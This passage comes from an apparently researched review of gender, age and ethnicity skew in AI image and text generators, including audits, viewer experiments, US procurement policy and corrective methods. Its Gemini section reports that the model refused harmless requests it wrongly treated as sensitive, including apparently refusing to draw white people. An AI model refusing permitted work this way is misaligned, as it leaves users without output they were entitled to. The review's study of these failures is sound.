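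where d_M is the distance of the model's share of men from 50%, and d_L is the same distance in the labour statistics. For example, Gen-4, a model from the company Runway, showed men in 96% of its images of male-dominated jobs, 46 points above an even split. The US workforce is 31 points above, so the model's skew was 48% larger. In female-dominated jobs it was 40% larger, and the average of the two gives Gen-4 its score of 44%.

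| | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Men in other jobs | Amplification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 17% | 50% | 0 |
| All 13 models | 93% | 23% | 68% | +10% on average |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 4% | 40% | +44% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96% | 16% | 44% | +26% |
| Titan Image Generator v2 (Amazon) | 75% | 20% | 60% | −14% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 38% | 44% | −59% |

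Gen-4 had the highest amplification score and the lowest overall share of men, 47%. An audit that only counted men and women across all the images would have ranked it among the most balanced models.

Amazon's two models, Titan and Nova Canvas, were the only ones with less skew than the workforce, but of the two, only Titan was closer to the workforce average than Gen-4, which exaggerated the skew. In male-dominated jobs, Titan was 6 points from the average, Gen-4 was 15 and Nova Canvas was 17. In female-dominated jobs, the gaps were 3, 13 and about 20 points.

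Together, the 13 models showed a larger share of men than the workforce has in all three groups of jobs, including the female-dominated ones. The paper's text states that the models showed *fewer* men than the workforce in female-dominated jobs, but its averages are 22.5% in the images and 17.0% in the labour statistics, so the text appears to reverse the direction of the difference. As in the Stable Diffusion audit, a general shift towards men accounts for much of the gap. The models also somewhat exaggerated the difference between male- and female-dominated jobs, whose shares of men are about 70 percentage points apart in the images and 64 in the workforce.

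Each model produced one image per prompt, so a single image changes a model's amplification score by about 6 points. Titan refused nine of the prompts for male-dominated jobs, so its figure for those jobs is based on 16 images. The labour statistics are second-hand, because they are the median answers of four chatbots asked to look them up. The study's author works for Aymara, the company whose tool wrote the prompts and scored the images. The difference between Gen-4 and Nova Canvas is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the ranking of the models between them is not reliable.

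### Portraits without an occupation

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, prompted eight openly available models, four Western and four Chinese, for a photorealistic portrait of "a person", with no occupation specified. They collected 1,000 faces from each model and compared them with United Nations figures for the world's population.

Women were 3% of the faces generated by the model Proteus and 95% of those generated by SANA. Only two models, Kolors and Wan2.1, came close to the real figure of just under 50%. The average across all eight was 42%, a mild skew that hardly any of the individual models showed. Most of them generated mainly one sex, even though the real split is too even to provide a clear majority to exaggerate.

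The results for age were more uniform. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the faces appeared to be between 20 and 39, and older people were scarce in all eight. This held whether Wei and colleagues compared the faces with the world population or with the population of the region where each model was made.

The results for ethnicity depended much more on which population was used for comparison. Three models produced over 80% White faces, compared with about 11% of the world's population. Some Western models, including SANA, came closer to the populations of the United States and Europe. A Western company might defend its model on that basis, although a request for "a person" doesn't specify a region. The same defence wouldn't work for most of the Chinese models, which produced too few Asian faces by Chinese standards, except for Hunyuan, whose faces were about 90% Asian.

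Small changes to the prompt altered who appeared. Kolors generated women in 46% of its portraits when the prompt was in English and 0.3% when it was in Chinese, though neither prompt mentioned sex. Asking for an "angry" person reduced the average share of faces aged 20–39 from 80% to 40%, and middle-aged faces made up most of the difference. Checking one attribute at a time can also miss combinations that are nearly absent. Of the 1,000 faces Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated, 17% were women, 14% were Black, and nearly all were young. If those traits were independent, about 23 of the faces would have been young Black women, but only 6 were.

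### Judging people by appearance

The people in these images don't exist, so they have no sex or ethnicity apart from how they look. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias* that this makes evaluation harder, because the usual definitions of diversity refer to social categories of living people. Image audits record what a program or a person infers from a face, whereas labour surveys record what respondents report about themselves and their households.

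Automated labels of sex seem reliable enough to detect large gaps. In the audit of 13 models, a human rater agreed with the automated label on 135 of 140 images, and most disagreements involved ambiguous cues such as a hidden face. *Newer Is Not Fairer* had a weaker check, in which one of its authors reviewed 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. An error rate of a few per cent can't explain a shortfall of 30 percentage points, but it matters for occupations near an even split. The labels are all binary, so the audits can't measure how often generators depict non-binary people.

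Ethnicity is harder to judge. Wei and colleagues planned separate categories for Latino and Indian faces, but their classifier was too inaccurate on them. When they asked 19 people to label faces, the raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89–97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The study combined these groups as "Others", so it can't detect a model that draws Indian faces but never Latino ones.

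The world figures for race are also rough. No global census of race exists, so Wei and colleagues mostly assigned each country's whole population to one group, with adjustments for countries such as the United States. A deviation of a few percentage points from these estimates means little, but the gap between 80% White faces in the images and 11% in the world estimate is large on any reasonable count.

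### Choosing the occupational category

Researchers must also decide which official category a prompt refers to. US statistics have no single category for "cleaner", so *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses a reference figure of 46% women, which averages janitors (29%) with maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). Women made up 8–20% of the cleaners in the images, which is 26 to 38 percentage points below the average, 9 to 21 below the figure for janitors and 69 to 81 below the figure for housekeepers.

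The choice also affects the audit's finding that men appeared in 57.6% of the images of historically female jobs. The audit counts "cleaner" as one of those jobs, even though the job's reference figure is below 50%. Men still appear in about 54% of the images of the other nine jobs, all of which have a clear female majority in reality.

"Scientist" raises a similar problem. The 48% figure covers the life, physical and social sciences together, but according to the audit, women make up about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. If the prompt produces someone like a physicist, the version that made 18% of its scientists women nearly matched the relevant workforce. The version with 1% did not match any of these fields. But a generator that always draws a physicist when a user asks for "a scientist" narrows the request.

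### Captions and prompts

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare generated images with training data instead of the workforce. Seshadri and colleagues traced most of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification to differences between the training captions and the prompts. For example, training images with "president" in the caption included heads of companies, sports teams and local associations, but the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" produced national leaders, often American ones. A difference in the share of women between those two sets of images doesn't show that the model amplified a gender imbalance in its training data.

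Using the training captions themselves as prompts removed the mismatch entirely and reduced average amplification from 12.57 percentage points to 0.68. Part of that drop is trivial, because many captions state the person's sex, and the model followed them 98% of the time. Captions that don't state it are a better test, and amplification for those was 2.05 points. They may still contain hints, such as clothing, that a bare prompt lacks.

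This is consistent with the theory that models trained on prediction mostly reproduce frequencies in context. Seshadri and colleagues propose reducing the mismatch by rewriting training captions to be more like users' prompts.

Some amplification remained unexplained after both adjustments to the training captions, and its size depended on the prompt's wording. It averaged 1.11 points for prompts that asked for "a photo of the face of" someone in an occupation and 8.72 points for those that asked for "a portrait photo of" them. Attorneys were mostly men in portraits but mostly women in pictures "at work". The averages exclude occupations in which the generated images leaned towards the opposite sex from the training images, so they measure exaggeration but not reversals.

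### OpenAI's corrections to DALL·E 2

A developer can also create a skew while preparing the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes this happening when the company removed violent and sexual images from the data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. To test the filter, OpenAI trained one version of an earlier generator on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

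The filter had cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and those containing "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter might be biased. But these cuts would shift an even split only to about 52% "man" and 48% "woman". The filter may have removed women unevenly across different kinds of picture, or the model may have exaggerated a small change.

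OpenAI responded by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had removed most often. In its example, a filter removes 75% of dog photos and 50% of cat photos from an evenly divided collection. Counting each remaining dog photo twice restores the balance. The weight for a real image was

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

where a classifier estimated the probability that the image came from the full or the filtered dataset. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. The target here was the unfiltered dataset, with whatever skew it already had.

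In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter". A generator that matched the world's population would show women as about half of firefighters, far above the US base rate of 8%.

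The company reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This ratio shows a visible change but not how accurate the result was, since a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% would both fit it.

OpenAI wrote only that the technique worked "at the system level". According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), researchers experimenting with the tool noticed that it seemed to add such words to prompts without telling the user. If a system adds "female" to a fraction a of the prompts that leave sex open, and the model would otherwise draw women in a share s of its images, the new share is

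a + (1 − a) × s

Suppose a system rewrites 30% of prompts, chosen at random, to ask for a woman. A model that draws women as 5% of firefighters would then draw 34%, and one that draws women as 87% of nurses would draw 91%. This fixed rule reduces the skew among firefighters but increases it among nurses. Matching the workforce would require a different rate for each occupation. The system would also need to recognise prompts that imply sex or race without mentioning them, such as a request for a medieval pope.

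### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as apparent refusals to draw white people. Google suspended the generation of images of people on 22 February, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported, and published an explanation the next day.

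Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google Search, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He added that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what it describes.

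Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning did not make exceptions for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. These faults are separate, since a system could refuse to draw white people without changing the race of a Viking. Raghavan denied that Google wanted either result, but he did not describe the tuning in enough detail for outsiders to check his account.

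The Gemini episode shows that a correction meant for open requests can override details that the context has already fixed, and that a large company can release a product with this fault. An attribute is unspecified only if both the prompt and its context leave it open. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't name an ethnicity, but its historical setting limits the plausible options much more than "a person walking a dog" does.

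The Gemini episode does not prove that every correction has this effect. The public evidence is a set of images that users shared because they were wrong, with no count of how many prompts produced them. Nobody can use it to calculate an error rate or to tell how well the same tuning worked on requests for dog walkers. A rule that matched today's population figures exactly would also produce inaccurate images of Vikings if it ignored the historical period, so the choice of target was not the only problem.

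The episode also doesn't show that an uncorrected generator is accurate. The Stable Diffusion versions that made most social workers men were wrong about the present. That error is harder to notice than one about the Vikings because no single image is false. Evidence from later products is also inconclusive. Nova Canvas drew fairly even numbers of men and women across ordinary jobs, but the audit of 13 models included no historical prompts. A proper test would give the same system both ordinary and historical prompts and measure errors with and without the correction, as some trials of corrective methods have done.

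Google did not apply a strong correction everywhere after the Gemini episode. In a July 2025 test through Google's developer interface, Imagen 4 drew men in 96% of its images of male-dominated jobs and 16% of those of female-dominated jobs. The Gemini chatbot may use additional instructions, so this result doesn't show what its users saw.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

The false images helped justify a federal policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Without naming Gemini, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google gave a narrower explanation, defending the decision to show a range of people but saying it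 was a mistake not to make exceptions.

The order concerns what the government buys, and it states that Washington should hesitate to regulate private products. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump urging all American companies to follow the same course. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles":

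- *Truth-seeking* requires truthful answers to prompts that seek factual information or analysis, with priority for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.
- *Ideological neutrality* forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

A false picture of the Founding Fathers conflicts with the aim of historical accuracy, but the order is much less clear about attributes that an ordinary prompt leaves unspecified. A request for a story about a nurse doesn't seek factual information, so the truth-seeking principle may not apply to it. The order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could cover a deliberate move towards equal numbers of men and women. But the order lets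 vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts (the standing instructions they give a model) and similar documents, so an openly stated correction might be acceptable. The order doesn't require outputs to match labour statistics or any other base rate.

The order also defines a language model as one that produces "natural-language responses", which excludes image generators, even though its most prominent example came from one. The implementing guidance, a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, covers them only in part. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies buying image or voice generators to use the guidance for documentation requirements "where practicable". New contracts for language models, however, must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11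 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI".

In 2026, agencies began to turn these principles into contract terms. A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, refers to AI systems as well as language models, so it could apply to an image generator. Contractors must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", including with pairs of prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible. If they don't correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

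The clause doesn't specify which distribution to measure demographic bias against. A contractor whose model showed women as 20% of software developers could cite labour statistics in its defence, while an official who expected equal shares could call the same result biased. The department's definition of bias, "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", doesn't settle which of them is right.

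Technology companies objected to similar terms from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft vague and hard to implement, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The alliance argued that language models give probabilistic answers, which makes perfect accuracy impossible, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable effort.

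The GSA issued its clause around the start of October 2026. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, found relief among some commenters on the draft, along with worries about how the clause would work in practice. Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The budget office's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

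## Studies of viewers and users

Most people see only a few of a model's outputs, so a skew can influence them only if a few examples can change what they believe or do. Researchers tested this on image search before image generators were common. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 image results for each of 45 occupations, collected in July 2013, with US labour statistics.

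The gender split in the search results was fairly close to that in the workforce, but shifted slightly towards men. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, the fitted curve put women in about 45% of the images. There was also weak evidence (p = 0.06) that the results exaggerated each occupation's existing gender imbalance. Together, the two distortions left too few women in the results for male-dominated occupations, but roughly cancelled out for female-dominated ones.

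### How far images move estimates

Kay and colleagues then asked people what percentage of the workers in various occupations are women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a set of search results in which they had changed the share of women, and immediately asked again. The fitted relationship was

second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the images

People who saw only women gave estimates 7 percentage points higher than people who saw only men, with a standard error of 2.4 points. People's first opinions had a much larger effect on their estimates.

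Ordinary skews would have smaller effects than this extreme comparison. If women are 20% of developers and a model shows 5%, the formula implies that estimates would be about 1 point lower than if people had seen an accurate set. An all-male set would lower them by 1.4 points, and an even split would raise them by 2.1. By this measure, for someone who knows the real figure, an even split would distort their estimate more than an all-male set would, though it would slightly correct the estimate of someone who thinks only 10% of developers are women.

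AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four preregistered experiments with generated faces. Participants were US residents from Prolific, an online panel. Each looked at six faces, answered questions about each person's appearance and then estimated a percentage. For each of the four questions, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any faces. The last two columns show how the estimates of people who saw faces compared with those of people who didn't.

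| Percentage to estimate | Skewed set | Varied set | After the skewed set | After the varied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant difference | Lower |
| Men among US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair | Higher | Lower |
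| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with head covers | Three with head covers, three without | Higher | Lower |

The all-male sets were typical of the generator, Stable Diffusion XL. It made 96% of its mathematicians men, so about 77% of random sets of six would contain no women. The all-White sets were less typical, at least for chefs. Only 61% of the generated chefs were White, so about 5% of random sets of six would be entirely White.

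The experiments probably overstate the effect on an ordinary viewer. Participants had to describe the relevant trait in every picture, such as the person's sex or facial hair, just before they estimated how common it was. Doing so made the pattern hard to miss and may have helped them guess the answer the researchers expected.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if people's original estimates were too high. The varied set for chefs, dietitians and journalists contained one White person among six faces (17%), although White people are a large majority of American workers. Anyone who treated those six faces as a representative sample would make a worse estimate.

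### Brief exposure and AI labels

Even a brief look at generated images can affect later choices. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Men of all ethnicities make up only 44.3% of US financial managers, so the images reversed the real majority.

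The experiment had 100 participants in two groups. In each of 100 rounds, they saw photographs of six people (a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman) and clicked on the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the other looked at abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

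The first group's choices of White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while the second group's fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. These changes differ by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 13). A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task found the same effect.

As in the bet on a developer's sex, participants in this test chose the most likely person rather than estimating a percentage. The 6-point increase in clicks therefore doesn't mean that their estimates of the share of White men rose by 6 points.

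Telling viewers that the pictures are artificial may not help. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the faces and others that an artist had, and found no significant difference between the two groups' estimates. They planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

The label did matter in another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answers, which were "sad" too often. By the last block, people who knew the answers came from an AI chose "sad" 61.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for people who believed the same answers came from another person, when the correct figure was 50%. The participants may have trusted the AI as an expert on the task, whereas a picture of an accountant is not presented as expert advice about the labour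 market.

There is less evidence about text. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to describe men and women in photographs. Stereotyped recommendations from GPT-3.5 made their first impressions more stereotyped, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the pattern. But a recommendation is a more direct suggestion than a character in a story.

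### Generated beauty and real job candidates

Most requests also leave attractiveness unspecified. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 550 US adults to rate generated faces and photographs of real people. The prompts for the generated faces never mentioned looks, but the raters found the faces from each of the 23 generators compared more attractive than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

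The researchers then tested whether such faces change how people judge real job candidates. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone rated the same 12 test candidates, who had ordinary photographs. Participants also saw eight other profiles, mixed in with these, whose pictures were ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. The written qualifications were the same in every group.

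Participants who saw the AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of the test candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the ordinary group and 78.2% in the retouched group. They also rated the test candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, on scales where the average was a little over 5. In this experiment, real people seemed worse by comparison with the images, whereas in the other experiments people's beliefs moved towards the images they had seen.

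The researchers chose AI faces with unusually high ratings, averaging 5.75 out of 7, while the ordinary photographs averaged 2.99. Typical generated faces would probably have a smaller effect. Retouching was a much weaker treatment because it only smoothed and brightened the skin, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI faces had an effect because they were artificial or because they were so attractive. The statistical evidence for the drop in interviews is also modest (p = 0.037).

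A lower rating for every real candidate may not change who gets hired. An employer with five interview places would still invite the same five people if all the ratings fell equally. The drop would matter if the employer used a fixed standard, or if some candidates had used AI to improve their own photographs.

### From a changed estimate to a harm

All of these experiments measured people's answers during or soon after exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts. Kay and colleagues suggest it could accumulate. They cite cultivation theory, originally about television, which holds that what people see in the media gradually shapes their beliefs about the world. If the effect does accumulate, even a 1-point effect could matter when millions of people see similar images every day.

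On the other hand, people in the image search experiment already had a good sense of the workforce after a lifetime of stereotyped media. The real shares of women explained about 72% of the variation in their first estimates. But that figure doesn't rule out long-term exaggeration, because it measures how closely the estimates and the real shares fit a straight line, not whether the estimates are correct. If people estimated 10% women wherever the real share was 30%, and 90% wherever it was 70%, the fit would be perfect.

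The participants were paid online volunteers, mostly in the United States. They may look at pictures more closely than someone scrolling through a website would, and may be more likely to guess what a study is about.

None of the experiments measured a career choice or a real hiring decision, and changes in people's estimates may be the wrong thing to measure. A girl considering engineering might not care whether women are 18% or 20% of engineers, but might care a great deal whether she ever sees a woman engineer. In that case, small shifts in estimates would understate the harm of an all-male set. They could also overstate it if people change their survey answers but behave as before.

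### The images people choose

Users may prefer stereotyped images. Kay and colleagues showed participants eight image search results at a time and asked them to choose one to illustrate the occupation in a business presentation. Both male and female participants tended to choose a picture of someone of the occupation's majority sex. They also thought a set of results matched the occupation better when it contained more people of that sex.

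The preference for the majority sex remained after the researchers adjusted for how professional, competent or provocative each person looked. Without that adjustment, the quality of the pictures could have explained the preference, because the search results made the minority sex look less professional. Many images of female construction workers, for example, were sexualised caricatures.

Even a slight preference of this kind among raters can lead to exaggeration when a model is tuned on their preferences. The study is only indirect evidence that raters have this preference, since people who rate images for an AI company work under different instructions than the study's participants did.

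It is less clear whether people prefer an exaggerated *set* of images to an accurate one. The fitted model implies that an all-male set of developers would get better ratings than a set with 20% women. But it assumes that ratings keep rising or falling steadily as the share of women changes, so it couldn't have detected a preference for sets that match the real share.

Users' choices also depend on what a generator offers them. A published summary of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. People made fewer stereotyped choices when fewer of the available AI images were stereotyped. Being aware of the problem didn't by itself stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

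### What represented groups ask for

People who see their own group in generated images have different concerns from someone choosing a slide for a presentation. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) reports reactions to Stable Diffusion 2.1 from an online task with 133 people and interviews with 14 users from different countries.

In the online task, participants viewed 50 images generated from a prompt for "a person", picked 20 and ranked them by how well they matched expectations. The image most often placed near the top was only 40th out of 50 in similarity to the rest of the set. The model's typical person therefore differed from the one people expected, although the task doesn't establish whether this was due to sex, ethnicity or something else about the pictures.

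Several interviewees wanted the images to roughly match the real population. A British woman had expected about equal numbers of men and women in images of people from the UK, but saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody like himself among the images of Canadians.

Others asked for less than a proportional share. An Indian man from a city accepted that most pictures of Indians would show rural people, because most Indians live in rural areas, but he had hoped that one or two images in 50 would show people like him. That would be 2–4%, far below the share of Indians who live in cities.

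For a very small group, even a model that matched the population exactly could fail to meet such a request. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh knew her group was a small minority, but was disappointed to find nobody like herself in 50 images. If a group makes up 1% of a population, about 60% of random sets of 50 will include none of its members. To guarantee that one appears, a generator would have to overrepresent the group or plan each set as a whole.

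Many complaints were about how people looked, not how often they appeared. A non-binary interviewee said the images made non-binary people look like "women-lite". The software had blacked out eight of the 50 images of Venezuelan women as too explicit. The Venezuelan interviewee was furious that many of the remaining ones were sexualised too, a problem that changing the share of women would not fix.

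*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) deals only with how people appear. It covers three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for little people in the United States. Each had assembled 400 photographs showing how its community wanted to be seen. A designated leader from each organisation then rated up to 300 generated images on a five-point scale, and the researchers trained a separate AI model on each leader's ratings.

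The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted images to show braille equipment correctly and to include blind students and blind people with careers. It hoped to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless because they have few job prospects. This is a reason to choose images for their effect on viewers, and it would still apply if few blind Kenyans currently had careers.

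The trained models' scores agreed only moderately with the leaders' ratings of new images, with a Kendall's tau of 0.22 to 0.50 across the three communities (1 would be perfect agreement). CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its prompt, had a tau of only 0.02 to 0.13. When used as filters, the trained models let through 20–50% of the images the leaders had rated as poor and 69–90% of the good ones.

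Each community's standard came from the ratings of one leader, who had consulted members first. The researchers chose this method to respect the communities' own representatives, but it can't show how much members disagree. The method also doesn't measure the diversity of a set of images, which the researchers treat as a separate matter.

### A vote on the nurse and the CEO

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, let users vote on what an image generator should do about gender stereotypes. Participants discussed the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", for which OpenAI's DALL·E might draw a female nurse and a male CEO, and then divided their votes among four options. There were two rounds, one with 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and one with 75 blind people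 in the United States. The table shows each option's average share of the votes, calculated from the published results for groups that used different voting rules.

| Option | Global South participants | Blind US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 13% | 10% |
| Use additional information about the user | 21% | 22% |
| Track and apply the user's preferences | 32% | 34% |
| Add specific flags or tags to requests | 24% | 33% |

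Few votes went to keeping the model as it was. But the researchers had introduced the topic as stereotypical bias, which probably made that option less attractive. The options were also about how the system should decide, so nobody could vote for a particular share of male nurses.

The vote therefore doesn't show whether people prefer realistic or equal shares, and none of the other studies put that choice to a representative sample of the public. A survey that did would need to offer specific percentages. Someone who asks for "more women" in a generator's images of developers could be satisfied with 20% or could want 50%, and either way they would be unhappy with a model that draws 5%.

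## Trials of corrective methods

A corrective method can make a model's outputs more varied, bring them closer to chosen proportions, or both. Increasing variety can also move outputs further from those proportions. For example, a model that portrays 85% of software developers as women is more varied than one that portrays them all as men, but it is much further from the US workforce. Many trials measure only variety, which is easier because it doesn't require choosing target proportions.

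### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature requires no training, but it damages the text. Slocum and colleagues asked a model tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO) for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the doctor was often "Dr. Amelia", caring for her father. At 1.4, the names and relatives varied more, but some stories turned into non-words and scraps of code halfway through. Above about 1.5, nearly every response was nonsense. Samplers that cut off very unlikely tokens allowed higher temperatures before this happened.

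Even if the text stayed fluent, no single temperature would give the right proportions for every job. Suppose a model makes 95% of developers men and 99% of nurses women. Matching the US workforce would take a temperature of about 2.1 for developers (log 19 / log 4) and 2.4 for nurses. If the model already matched the workforce, any increase in temperature would make its proportions less accurate.

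In the stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected from Olmo 3, raising the temperature by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71. That would lower a 60% share of women to 52%. Olmo 3 overrepresented women in most jobs, so the higher temperature probably brought its stories closer to the labour statistics on average, but the same setting could have the opposite effect in another model.

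Raising the temperature does not always restore variety. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B picked flight destinations one at a time, and its picks were concentrated on very few answers at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1. When prompted for the whole distribution in one reply, the same model gave a wide spread.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

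*Verbalized Sampling* turns that observation into a prompting method. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee". Someone who wants 100 jokes sends the request 20 times, because quality drops when a single reply contains too many. In some variants, the model reasons first or gives more answers in later turns. The user can also ask only for answers below some probability, such as 0.05, to get more unusual ones.

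Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives one particular joke, but when asked for a *distribution* of jokes, its reply should resemble the range of jokes in the training text.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more, and Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

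The method may help even without the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a prompt that only asks for a list of all possible answers. The paper's score, *diversity coverage*, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. The table shows the scores for 50 answers.

| | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
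|---|---|---|
| Simple questions, plain list | 89% | 90% |
| Simple questions, Verbalized Sampling | 79% | 69% |
| Open-ended requests, plain list | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended requests, Verbalized Sampling | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The simple questions have a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America. Part of the gap on these questions came from the placement of the instructions, which the original Verbalized Sampling prompt puts in the system prompt. When Liu and colleagues instead added a request for probabilities to their own prompt, Llama scored 90% on the simple questions and GPT-4o scored 84%. Asking for many answers at once therefore seems to matter more than asking for probabilities. But both models are old, and Verbalized Sampling's inventors found larger gains in stronger models.

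Lists have drawbacks too. For models picked at random, 50 answers included about 14 distinct ones when requested one at a time and 28 when requested as a list, but the average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Answers further down a list tended to be worse. On a second set of questions, listed answers were about a third as long as those requested one at a time.

None of these scores measures proportions, because coverage counts each distinct answer once, however often it appears. Suppose a model is asked for five developer profiles and a probability for each, and it writes three men and two women, giving the women probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. A reader of the whole list sees 40% women. A program that draws one profile at random using the stated probabilities would show a woman 20% of the time, and a program that always shows the most likely profile might never show a woman.

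Whether the stated probabilities are accurate is therefore a separate question. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the Verbalized Sampling paper mainly evaluates diversity, and its appendix checks the probabilities against how often each answer occurs in a body of text. That is the right check for recovering what a base model learned, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities match the workforce. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models with real human behaviour on nine tasks, and most general-purpose models came closer when they stated the distribution than when researchers sampled from them repeatedly. This result gives some support for having the model state percentages and letting ordinary software make the random draw.

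### Stating the target in the prompt

Users can also tell the model what proportions to follow, an approach that *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) found promising. Without instructions, the probability that a model used a female pronoun for an occupation had a correlation of about 0.6 with women's real share of the job. Plain-language instructions could steer large models towards different ideas of what counts as bias. When told to avoid stereotypes, the models moved towards neutral pronouns or an even choice between "he" and "she", without being told to do either. However, correlation shows only whether the probabilities rise and fall with the real shares, so a model that exaggerates every imbalance could still score highly.

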